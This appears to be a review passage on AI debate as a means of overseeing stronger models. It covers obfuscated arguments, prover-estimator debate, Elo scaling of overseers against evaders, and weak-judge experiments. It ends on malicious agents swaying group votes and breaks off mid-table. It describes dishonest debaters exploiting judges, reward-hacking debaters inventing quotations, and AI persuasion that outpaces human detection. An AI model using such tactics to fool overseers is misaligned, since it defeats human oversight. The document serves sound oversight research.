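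In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters kept finding loopholes. Some avoided precise answers, so the researchers made the debaters state explicit claims and objections. Others made ambiguous statements early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers let the opponent question a saved copy of the speaker, which wouldn't know which part of the argument the debate had moved on to. A subtler problem involved probabilities. If a claim has a 98% chance of being right and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, a judge who simply rewards the better guess will side with the dishonest debater 98% of the time. The researchers therefore scored the debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities.

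These repairs did not stop obfuscated arguments, and Barnes and Christiano wrote that they had no fix for them. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes that nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time. The honest debater says that the number isn't prime and cites a test that can establish this without finding the factors. The dishonest debater says that it is prime because, apart from 1 and itself, it has no factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. At least one of these two claims about factors must be false, but the honest debater can't say which. About a thousand correct answers to such questions, each halving the range, would be enough to find a factor.

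Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that a judge who knows factoring is hard might see through this example, which they chose for its simplicity. But for all the physics questions they had been studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string, they found they could construct obfuscated arguments that they couldn't tell from honest ones.

The dishonest debater can easily follow the recipe without knowing which of its claims are false. It picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then supports that claim with another of the same kind, and so on. After many rounds, it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

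Now suppose the argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and exactly one is faulty. The judge can check one step. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but doesn't know where the fault is, so it picks a step at random and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Otherwise, the judge checks the step and finds nothing wrong. A judge who started out thinking that the argument was as likely to be faulty as sound should then lower the probability of a fault only from 50% to 49.97%. The judge would have to check 900 steps to have a 90% chance of finding the fault.

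The judge can't simply side with a debater who claims that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument of 1,000 sound steps. If the judge accepts objections that don't identify a flawed step, long honest arguments will lose, but requiring debaters to identify the step will let obfuscated arguments win.

An honest debater may know that a conclusion is false but be unable to show where the argument for it fails, because their reason for disbelieving it may be unrelated to the argument's steps. The primality test, for example, can show that a number is composite without revealing its factors. Similarly, an expert may know the answer to a physics question from experience with similar problems, but that experience may not help them find the bad step in an unfamiliar derivation. The expert can offer a separate argument for the truth,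 but making it understandable to a layperson may also take many steps. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

Some long arguments are safer because a few errors can't overturn them. If a conclusion can be false only when at least 100 of the argument's 1,000 steps are wrong, then checking 22 steps at random has a 90% chance of finding an error in any argument for a false conclusion. This is why Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted with arguments that are either small or robust. They also believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

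The problem can arise even between equally capable debaters, which makes it worse than an ordinary capability gap. In the worst case, a dishonest debater can produce an argument in polynomial time that an honest one would need exponential time to refute. The honest agent would then have to be far stronger than its opponent. It is less clear how often this would happen with trained models. The 2020 post gives no win rates, and it describes the tactic as less obviously useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater had easier ways to cause confusion.

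Barnes and Christiano added that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, people can trust only conclusions that have a proof checkable with that amount of work. The doubly-efficient theorem, published three years later, roughly reaches this limit. Going beyond it requires giving the honest debater a different task.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, relieve Bob of having to find the fault. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Alice, the prover, has to show that his estimates are wrong. The debate goes as follows:

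1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's probability.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the question into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
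4. A random draw from these probabilities implies an answer to the question. Alice gains if this answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The amount depends on the size of the difference.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the new question, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. At the last level, a human judges the remaining claim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from that judgement, and in which direction.

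After the first reward, the game is zero-sum between Alice and Bob. The stakes rise each round, so the human judgement at the end counts most.

In the earlier example, a false argument has one fault in 1,000 steps. Here, neither debater can locate the fault. To keep the arithmetic simple, Alice presents all the steps in a single round, though three rounds of ten subclaims each would be more realistic because Bob's work rises steeply with the number of subclaims per round. Bob says that the conclusion is certainly false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that each step is therefore 99.9% likely to be right. Alice must pick a step and say whether 99.9% is too low or too high. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so her average gain is zero. She would do no better by saying it is too high. Bob therefore avoids losing to an obfuscated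 argument even though he doesn't know where it goes wrong.

Suppose instead that Alice's argument is sound and Bob dishonestly gives the same estimates. She can pick any step, say that 99.9% is too low, and gain 0.001 every time. Honesty therefore scores higher by only 0.001 points, which is a very weak training signal.

The signal is faint because Bob can cast total doubt on the conclusion while casting very little on any single step. A stability assumption limits this. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold has ρ = 1,000. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors contrast this with a case where two thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective, and the conclusion is that most do. That conclusion fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable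 studies are overturned, so ρ is only 4.

Stability also affects how many debates training would take. In ordinary recursive debate with three rounds of ten subclaims, a Bob who picks subclaims at random catches a single flaw about once in 1,000 debates. In prover-estimator debate, the number of debates needed for a useful signal grows with ρ to the power of the number of rounds. For three rounds and a ρ of 4, that power is 64.

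Alice needs only one stable way to break up the question, but if she can't find one, she will lose on average even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because rejecting a true argument is safer than accepting a false one. They suggest that mathematical proofs, which often depend on every step, could go to a proof-checking program such as Lean, leaving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Their protocol stops the liar from benefiting from obfuscated arguments, but some honest debaters with fragile arguments also lose.

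### How comparable is "comparable"?

According to the paper's abstract, an honest debater can win under the stability assumption with computational efficiency "comparable to their opponent". The theorem is more favourable to an honest Alice than this suggests, and less favourable to an honest Bob.

Let *R* be Alice's reward and *d* the number of rounds. If Alice can answer every subclaim in a stable argument correctly, then on nearly all questions her expected reward is

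E[*R*] ≥ 1/ρ^(*d*+1)

against any Bob of any size. She doesn't have to keep up with him at all.

For Bob, the theorem says that for every Alice there is some Bob who holds her average reward to

E[*R*] ≤ *p*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where *p* is the share of questions that Alice answers correctly and η is a small error. An Alice who answers only half the questions correctly therefore gets, on average, about half the reward that a truthful Alice can count on. This holds even if her arguments are unstable and obfuscated. It doesn't mean that Bob wins every debate, since the guarantee is an average over many questions.

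But this Bob may need much more computing than Alice. The bound on his size is O(*q* 2^(3*q*) *n* *d*²/η²), where *q* is the number of subclaims in a round and *n* is the length of the question. Each elementary operation in this count may be a call on one of Alice's abilities. Adding one subclaim per round makes the bound more than eight times larger, and halving η makes it four times larger. η has to be well below 1/ρ^(*d*+1), or it will outweigh the difference between honesty and dishonesty. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this means well below 1/256, so the factor 1/η² alone is more than 65,536. The bound improves on ordinary recursive debate because it doesn't depend on how hard Alice's subclaims are, so she can no longer force Bob to factor a huge number, for instance, by choosing awkward steps.

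The theorem therefore assumes a strong form of parity, in which Bob can draw on all of Alice's abilities. In the example with 1,000 steps, suppose Alice knows that step 417 is faulty and Bob can't tell. He spreads his doubt evenly, as before. She picks step 5, says his 99.9% confidence in it is too low, and gains 0.001 every time. An honest Alice would gain exactly as much, so the judge can no longer use payments to tell a liar from an honest debater. If Bob could recognise the fault as Alice does, he would put all his doubt on step 417, and she would gain nothing.

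An older and weaker trusted model in Bob's role would have no such guarantee. It might still succeed, because the theorem shows how much computing is enough for Bob, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much he needs. A copy of Alice with a much larger computing budget comes closer to the Bob in the theorem, but a developer would have to trust the copy to try its best.

The developer would still have to find the right Bob. The proof builds him by starting with uniform probabilities and repeatedly correcting them wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. Nobody can carry out this procedure on a hard problem, because each correction requires knowing the truth, which would take exponential computation. So a suitable Bob exists and isn't too large, but whether training would find him is an empirical question.

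The main theorem has also needed correction, because an earlier version defined stability by conditional probabilities. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

### Fixed thresholds and moving ones

An honest agent faces a fixed threshold if a certain level of ability is enough to beat an opponent of any strength. It faces a moving threshold if it needs more ability as its opponent gets stronger. In the same protocol, the threshold can be fixed for one honest role and moving for the other.

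| The honest agent's task | What it must be able to do | How strong the opponent may be |
|---|---|---|
| Report the result of a program | Run the program and keep a record | Any strength short of breaking the hash function |
| Refute a false argument written out in full | Carry out every step and predict human judgements of it | Unlimited |
| Defend a true answer in prover-estimator debate | Answer every subclaim of a stable argument | Unlimited |
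| Refute a false answer in prover-estimator debate | Draw on its opponent's abilities, with more computing | No more capable, and with less computing |
| Refute an obfuscated argument in ordinary recursive debate | Find a fault that may be infeasible to find | Equal, or even weaker |

These tasks differ in what determines how much work the honest agent has to do. In refereed delegation, the program determines this before anyone disagrees. In doubly-efficient debate, it depends on the length of an argument that Alice has to write out in full. But in recursive debate, the dishonest agent decides how to break up the question, so it can choose pieces that are hard to check.

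Checking a company's accounts against its receipts probably has a fixed threshold, as does checking whether a review of medical studies followed its own inclusion rules. Judging whether a research strategy will work probably doesn't, because the reasons on both sides rest on experience that is hard to write out step by step.

A fixed threshold may still be too high for the honest agent to meet. An honest server that can't finish running the program will lose to any opponent that can, and to many that only pretend to have finished. The proofs also assume that the honest agent follows its strategy without mistakes. Real agents make mistakes, and a more capable opponent is more likely to know where, as when Alice hides the extra prime in a range that Bob tends to get wrong. The capability gap can therefore matter even when the threshold is fixed in theory.

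Some of these tasks may not need an honest opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies doubly-efficient protocols with a single prover for computations that consult an oracle. Where such a protocol applies, the verifier checks the prover directly, so there is no second debater who could be too weak. This may not be the most efficient approach, though. For ordinary computations, *Refereed Learning* describes protocols with several servers as simpler and significantly more efficient than those with one.

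Developers can also partly choose which kind of threshold their trusted agent faces. Suppose a new model has written a large piece of software and an older model has to review it. If the new model only has to explain the parts that the older one questions, it can hide a flaw in a part the older model wouldn't think to question. If it must justify every function in steps that a person could check, the older model only has to be good enough to check those steps. But the explanations are then much longer, and the developer has to reject any software that the new model can't explain this way.

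## How much does a capability gap hurt when a judge decides?

Chess has a formula for how often a weaker player beats a stronger one, and AI researchers have borrowed it to study debate. Each player has an Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Against an opponent whose rating is *D* points higher, a player wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

If the ratings are equal, each player wins half the time. The weaker player wins about 24% of the time at a gap of 200 points, about 9% at 400 points, and about 1% at 800.

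Applying this formula to debate requires strong assumptions. A single number has to describe a debater's overall ability, even though a debater may know a lot and explain it badly. Only the difference between the ratings matters, so a 200-point gap should have the same effect between two beginners as between two experts. The formula also has no term for correctness, so a debater who is 400 points behind has a 9% chance of winning whether it defends the right answer or the wrong one.

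There are exceptions in both directions. In refereed delegation, the honest server beats dishonest servers of almost any strength. In debate, an obfuscated argument can defeat an honest debater who is as strong as the liar.

A simple repair is to give the honest side some extra points. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the judge sided with the honest program on 88.9% of images, although both programs were equally able. By the formula, a player who wins that often is 361 points ahead. If the truth were always worth 361 points, a weaker honest debater would do much better:

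| How far the honest debater is behind | Wins if truth gives no advantage | Wins if truth is worth 361 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 89% |
| 200 points | 24% | 72% |
| 400 points | 9% | 44% |

Even with this advantage from arguing for the truth, a judge would be right more often by tossing a coin than by trusting the outcome of a debate with a 400-point gap. The advantage probably isn't constant. A stronger liar may find lies that are harder to refute, which would shrink the advantage as the gap grows.

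Skill at debating seems to fit roughly on a single scale. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) describes seven tournaments among the same four language models, each with a different model as judge. Six judges ranked the debaters in the same order, with Mistral Large first and Mistral 7B last. The seventh judge, Mistral 7B, was the weakest and couldn't tell the debaters apart. The ranking doesn't show whether the stronger models win because they are right more often or just because they argue better.

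### Separate ratings for overseers and adversaries

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) applied the Elo formula to games between an overseer, called the Guard, and an adversary that tries to defeat the oversight, called the Houdini. They gave each model separate ratings as Guard and Houdini, so a model can be rated better at catching liars than at lying. They chose the ratings that best fitted the win rates between all pairs of models.

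They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability. As a measure of general ability, they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of different chatbots. They expected skill at a game, *E*, to depend on general ability, *g*, in three stretches:

- *E* = *E*₁ when *g* is at or below a lower threshold *g*₁
- *E* = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁) when *g* is between the thresholds
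- *E* = *E*₂ when *g* is at or above an upper threshold *g*₂

Between a lower and an upper threshold, each point of general ability adds α points of skill at the game. Below the lower threshold, a player is too weak for extra ability to matter, like a toddler at chess. Above the upper threshold, a player has nothing left to learn, like a perfect player of tic-tac-toe.

Engels and colleagues tested this idea on a counting game. Players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose, so more intelligence can't improve on that strategy. When language models wrote programs to play the game, the programs' ratings followed the predicted pattern, with some deviations among the weaker models.

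In their Debate game, two debaters argue for three rounds before a judge. The judge is the Guard, and both debaters count as the Houdini, even the one telling the truth, so the game measures the gap between the judge and the debaters. It doesn't test a weak honest debater against a strong dishonest one.

This also explains the main result. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch common falsehoods, better judges got higher ratings, but better debaters did not. A more capable model argues better for both the wrong answer and the right one, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Engels and colleagues found similar patterns in two other question sets, but in a fourth, ratings were mostly flat for judges too. They used only 20 questions from each set. The result is good news for debate between equals, but the effects would no longer cancel out if one debater were more capable than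 the other.

Mafia is closer to the case of an agent who hides among honest ones. Five villagers, who are the Guards, play against one Mafia player whose identity they don't know. At night, the Mafia player eliminates someone. During the day, everyone talks and then votes to expel a suspect. The villagers win if they expel the Mafia player, who wins if only one villager is left. Skill rose with general ability in both roles, but faster for villagers, so extra intelligence helped more with detecting deception than with deceiving. Engels and colleagues tried only this arrangement of players, and warn that others might give different results.

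### Several small steps instead of one large one

If an overseer has little chance against a much stronger model, it might do better to approach that model gradually. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If this works, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so with *n* steps the chance of success is

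*P*(*n*) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ, where *p*ⱼ = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H*ⱼ − *G*ⱼ)/400)).

*G*ⱼ is the overseer's rating as a Guard in step *j*, and *H*ⱼ is the rating of the model it oversees as a Houdini.

A simple case shows when this helps. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings, and that the game gives the overseer a head start of *b* points. If the steps divide a general gap of *D* points equally, the formula becomes

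*P*(*n*) = [1 / (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *b*)/400))]^*n*.

For a gap of 400 points, it gives:

| Overseer's head start | One step of 400 points | Two steps of 200 | Four steps of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when neither side has a head start. Smaller steps make things worse in that case because the overseer is more likely to lose than win each one and has to win them all. With a head start, small steps help a little in this table, though each extra step is another chance to fail. The gains can be much larger when the gap and the head start are both larger than those in the table.

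They then used the slopes and starting points from their experiments to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed at a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate's success rate is far higher than the other games', but it is less than two percentage points above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. Engels and colleagues point out this baseline and say that random players almost never win the other three games.

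For Mafia, the 13.5% estimate seems too pessimistic. The villagers get two votes before they lose. If they expelled players at random, they would catch the Mafia player in about 38% of games when play begins with a vote, or 47% when it begins with a killing, both well above the estimate. A much cleverer Mafia player may talk the villagers into choices worse than random ones, or the estimate may be wrong.

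The estimate may be unreliable because no pair of models in the study had a gap of 400 points. Their general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274. The success rates come from extending straight lines beyond the data, and they leave out the upper plateau where more ability stops helping. Engels and colleagues also simulated only single steps. The nested formula multiplies the success rates of these steps as though the steps were independent and a model became trustworthy once its overseer had won. But a judge who picks the right side of a debate learns much more about the question debated than about whether the debaters would make honest overseers.

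### Judges who are weaker than both debaters

Most experiments with judged debate have also varied the gap between debaters and judge. In an influential early experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024), debaters could read and quote from a long text, while the judge saw only short quotations from it that a tool had checked. Judges chose the right answer more often after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer. They also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. These results were encouraging, but the judge's main handicap was being unable to read the full text.

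In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested judges with other handicaps. They drew 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. The debaters in the main experiments were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges ranged from a much smaller model to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Debate beat consultancy in every task, but the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy easy to beat.

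A harder test was whether the judge did better with a debate than without any help. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, though a judge who could read the text didn't need the debate. In the other tasks, debate helped a little or not at all. Kenton and colleagues suggested that training might partly explain this, since developers train models to answer questions directly much more than to judge debates.

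Kenton and colleagues also had two hopeful results. In one test, an AI chose which answer to defend. When it argued alone, it convinced the judge of wrong answers as easily as right ones. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at noticing wrong answers and only a bit worse at accepting right ones. The researchers also gave the debaters Elo ratings and found that stronger debaters led to more accurate judgements, though the effect was more modest than in earlier studies. This is evidence that better debaters can help judges reach the right answer, but it doesn't show that judges stay accurate when only the debater defending the wrong answer improves.

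A judge may also be too weak to benefit from a debate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a review of safety methods, cites Irving and Askell's suggestion that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. The review warns that weak language models may therefore be poor substitutes for people in debate experiments. The models may fail because they can't reason about arguments, and that wouldn't tell us how well a thoughtful person would judge a much cleverer AI.

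Later work has made it clearer which gap matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a test on programming and logic problems whose answers the researchers could all check. One copy of a strong model proposed an answer, another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. The last column of the table shows how much higher the judge scored than with consultancy. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

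| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

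The changes of 1.4 and −0.2 points are too small to distinguish from zero. A gap in problem-solving alone doesn't explain the pattern. Qwen3.5-35B solved 13 percentage points more problems than its judge and didn't clearly help, while Qwen3.5-122B helped a great deal with a lead of less than nine points. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs without a clear gain, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without testing them. Because they tested only five pairs, the researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

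In the same experiment, a critic was most useful for catching wrong answers. In the three pairs that gained, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. One critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. An honest agent that is weak at long debates might therefore still be useful, provided it is better than the judge at spotting mistakes and can state them once.

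People may be better judges than weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology. About half of the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. The share of human judges who picked the correct one of two statements rose from 41.3% before the debates to 57.6% afterwards. Consultancy didn't help them. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this fall could be due to chance.

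People's accuracy did improve, but random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Much of the gain came from correcting mistaken beliefs. The honest side in each debate was also as capable as the dishonest one, which is the most favourable case for the judge.

### When one debater is stronger than the other

Few experiments pit debaters of different strength against each other. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2026) comes close. It uses 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models gave different answers and exactly one was right. GPT-4o debated Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 debated Kimi K2 Thinking. Each model defended its own answer for five turns before a much weaker judge, either GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B.

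| How the judge decides | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone, without any help | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After reading each model's separate case | 57.0% |
| By always choosing the stronger model's answer | 64.6% |

The last row is derived from the accuracy of the stronger model in each pair (Claude Sonnet 4 or Kimi K2 Thinking), and Jiang and colleagues didn't test it as a procedure. A judge who knew which model was usually better could have done better by always picking that model's answer than by listening to what the two models said. A safety scheme can't rely on this, though, because the stronger model may be the one that nobody trusts.

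The increase from 19.6% to 49.2% only brought accuracy to about chance, because the debate had already narrowed the choice to two answers, one of them right, and picking at random would give 50%. The judge also did worse, on average, when the models argued with each other than when it read their separate cases, so on these questions the rebuttals may have done more to confuse the judge than to expose mistakes.

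On the hardest questions, from Humanity's Last Exam, judges did worse than chance in all four combinations of judge and debaters, with accuracies between 32.6% and 44.3%. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that weak judges can do worse than random guessing, whereas their theory assumes that a judge with no ability of its own would choose between the two answers at random. Unless the judges often picked an answer neither side was defending, they must have found the wrong side more convincing.

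The averages don't measure how often the stronger model won debates in which it was wrong, which we would need to know to tell how much the gap between debaters hurts. The models also weren't trying to deceive anyone. Jiang and colleagues assume that the debaters follow their instructions and reason reliably, and acknowledge that a fundamentally dishonest model would be a problem for debate and for their own method.

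Other experiments offer only indirect evidence. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) reports on debates between models that differ in how accurately they answer questions about images. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but their performance depended on which two models were debating. The paper calls a model deceptive if it convinces the judge more often than it is right, so a model can count as deceptive without intending to deceive. If a strong debater is right 65% of the time but wins 80% of its debates, the judge accepts a false answer in at least 15% of them.

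The strength of the debaters may matter less to a very weak judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges assessed claims about Covid and the climate. With a single adviser, judges did better when the adviser was right and much worse when it was confidently wrong. GPT-4o was more sensitive to the quality of its adviser, while a weak adviser swayed the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B as much as a strong one did. Debate made both judges more consistent, though the order of the speakers and the strength of the models still affected the results. A judge like Qwen may give a weak honest debater a more equal chance, but only because it responds similarly to good and bad arguing, which doesn't help it find the truth.

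A small 2025 test pitted a weak trusted debater against a much stronger untrusted one, but it had only 73 usable samples and no comparison with debaters of equal strength, so it can't show how much the gap mattered. A good test would use the same questions and judge throughout and strengthen only the dishonest debater. The results would show whether the truth is worth a fixed number of points, as in the earlier table, or whether its advantage disappears as the gap grows.

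### Does skill at debating favour the truth?

Supporters of debate hope that, as debaters improve, their best strategy will be to argue validly for true conclusions. Critics answer that the best strategy is to say whatever most persuades the judge. The two strategies are the same only if the judge never finds a bad argument more persuasive than the correct reply.

If a judge has a systematic bias, two perfect debaters will both appeal to it. Improving the debaters doesn't remove the bias and may make them better at exploiting it. Markets have a similar problem. If shoppers always overestimate how much they will enjoy sweets, even a perfectly efficient market will produce too many, because it supplies what people will pay for, which isn't quite what is good for them.

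Lies can also be shorter than the truth. For example, a judge in 1800 might have to decide whether surgeons should wash their hands before operating. The dishonest debater can say that the surgeon's hands are clean, and they look clean to the judge. The honest debater has to explain that there are living things too small to see, and the other side can ridicule each step of the explanation. Critics suspect that on complicated questions, a sufficiently skilled debater could persuade a person of either answer about equally easily.

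Defenders reply that the honest debater only has to make washing seem more plausible than not washing, which doesn't require teaching the judge biology. It could propose comparing two wards, one where surgeons wash their hands and one where they don't, and ask why fewer patients die in the first. Showing a flaw in a lie usually takes less time than explaining the whole truth. The debate also follows only one line of argument, so the honest side doesn't have to defend every part of its explanation at once.

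Defenders add that ordinary public argument is a poor guide to how a judged debate would go. People arguing in public often want to look good or support their friends, and their audience may not care much about the answer. A safety researcher who judges a debate does care, and can reject a proposal that is too complicated and ask for a simpler one. Rejecting complicated proposals protects the judge from some tricks, but it also rules out true answers that can't be simplified.

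A judge may still feel sure too early, as in the holiday debate, especially when a false claim fits what the judge already believes. The judge from 1800 might well have decided before anyone mentioned the wards.

The defenders' strongest reply, that the opponent will expose any deception, assumes the debaters are about equally capable. A weaker honest debater may not think of comparing the wards. If it does, the stronger opponent may answer that one ward has better air, and the weaker debater then has to think of a good response to that. So the defenders may be right when the debaters are evenly matched, while the critics' view may hold when there is a capability gap.

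*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies models trained with an AI judge's verdicts as rewards. "Reward hacking" means earning those rewards without doing the task properly. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible answers to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the mathematical problems itself. Its verdicts were least reliable when it heard only one debater, more reliable when a second debater could criticise the first, and most reliable when the first could also reply. The trained model's accuracy followed the same order.

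But the debaters also learned to sway the judge with tactics other than sound argument. Bob routinely made up quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question, instead of criticising the mathematics. Alice began using bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob in her replies. A program can easily catch an invented quotation, as in the experiments by Khan et al. and Kenton et al. A misleading selection of real quotations would be much harder to catch, and a more capable debater would be better at making one.

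### What better persuaders do to human listeners

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems can already out-argue skilled people, which makes the dispute matter more. Their four experiments included 18,978 written conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, each listener rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked about it with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in rating minus the change that followed a chat about something non-political.

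The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists at a major international competition and four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved listeners by 8.3 points, which was 4.6 points less than the AI systems did. Later, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. No human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

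The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and limited its messages to about the debaters' length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

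Listeners were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought it had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. This is probably the study's most worrying result for a human judge, because the judge will often not notice a false statement until the other debater points it out. The judge's protection therefore depends on how many of these statements that debater can find.

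These conversations weren't debates, however. There was no opponent, the proposals had no agreed right answer, and the listeners had no particular reason to resist persuasion. A judge who has heard both sides and wants to be right should be harder to mislead. The experiment also compared AI with people, who type slowly, whereas an older, trusted AI could produce long messages as quickly as a newer model.

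Limits on length would take away some of a strong debater's advantage, and the rules of debate already call for short statements. But equal limits still favor a debater who makes false claims, because a false claim takes a few words and refuting it often takes several sentences. A debater who has to answer 12 claims in 50 words will leave most of them unrefuted. Recursive debate would help by narrowing the dispute to one claim, as long as the honest debater picks a claim it can refute.

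The researchers also tested whether AI could change what people do. In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. A debater might likewise persuade the judge to run code, the danger that motivated the proposal to shut the moderator in a box.

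When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This does little to help a judge who has to decide as soon as the debate ends, when the effect is strongest. Waiting wouldn't clearly favour the honest side either, since the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

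## How can a few unaligned agents move a group that outnumbers them?

A few unaligned agents can't outvote the rest of a group, so they need some other advantage. Simple mathematical models can start with a minority that has only its votes, then add these advantages one at a time.

### Votes alone

The usual argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and that each voter independently picks the right one with the same probability *p*. If *p* is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, that chance falls as the group grows, so no group does better than a single voter.

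"Independently" means that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Copies of the same model probably don't meet this condition, because they share the same training and therefore many of the same blind spots. Suppose each copy is right 90% of the time, but half of its mistakes come from trick questions that fool every copy. The majority can then be right at most 95% of the time, no matter how many copies vote.

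Suppose nine honest agents decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote. Each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The group is right 99.9% of the time, because the vote goes wrong only if at least five agents are wrong. If two malicious agents who always vote for the wrong answer replace two of the honest ones, at least five of the remaining seven must be right for the group to be right, which happens 97.4% of the time. The malicious agents lower the group's accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, however capable they are, because each has only one vote.

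### Votes and persuasion

In a group deliberation, the agents talk before they vote. Suppose the two malicious agents talk each honest agent who has the right answer out of it with probability *q*. An honest agent then votes correctly with probability *p* = 0.9(1 − *q*), and the group is right with probability

*P* = *p*⁷ + 7*p*⁶(1 − *p*) + 21*p*⁵(1 − *p*)².

The three terms are the chances that exactly seven, six or five of the honest agents vote correctly.

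| Chance of talking an honest agent out of the right answer | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97.4% |
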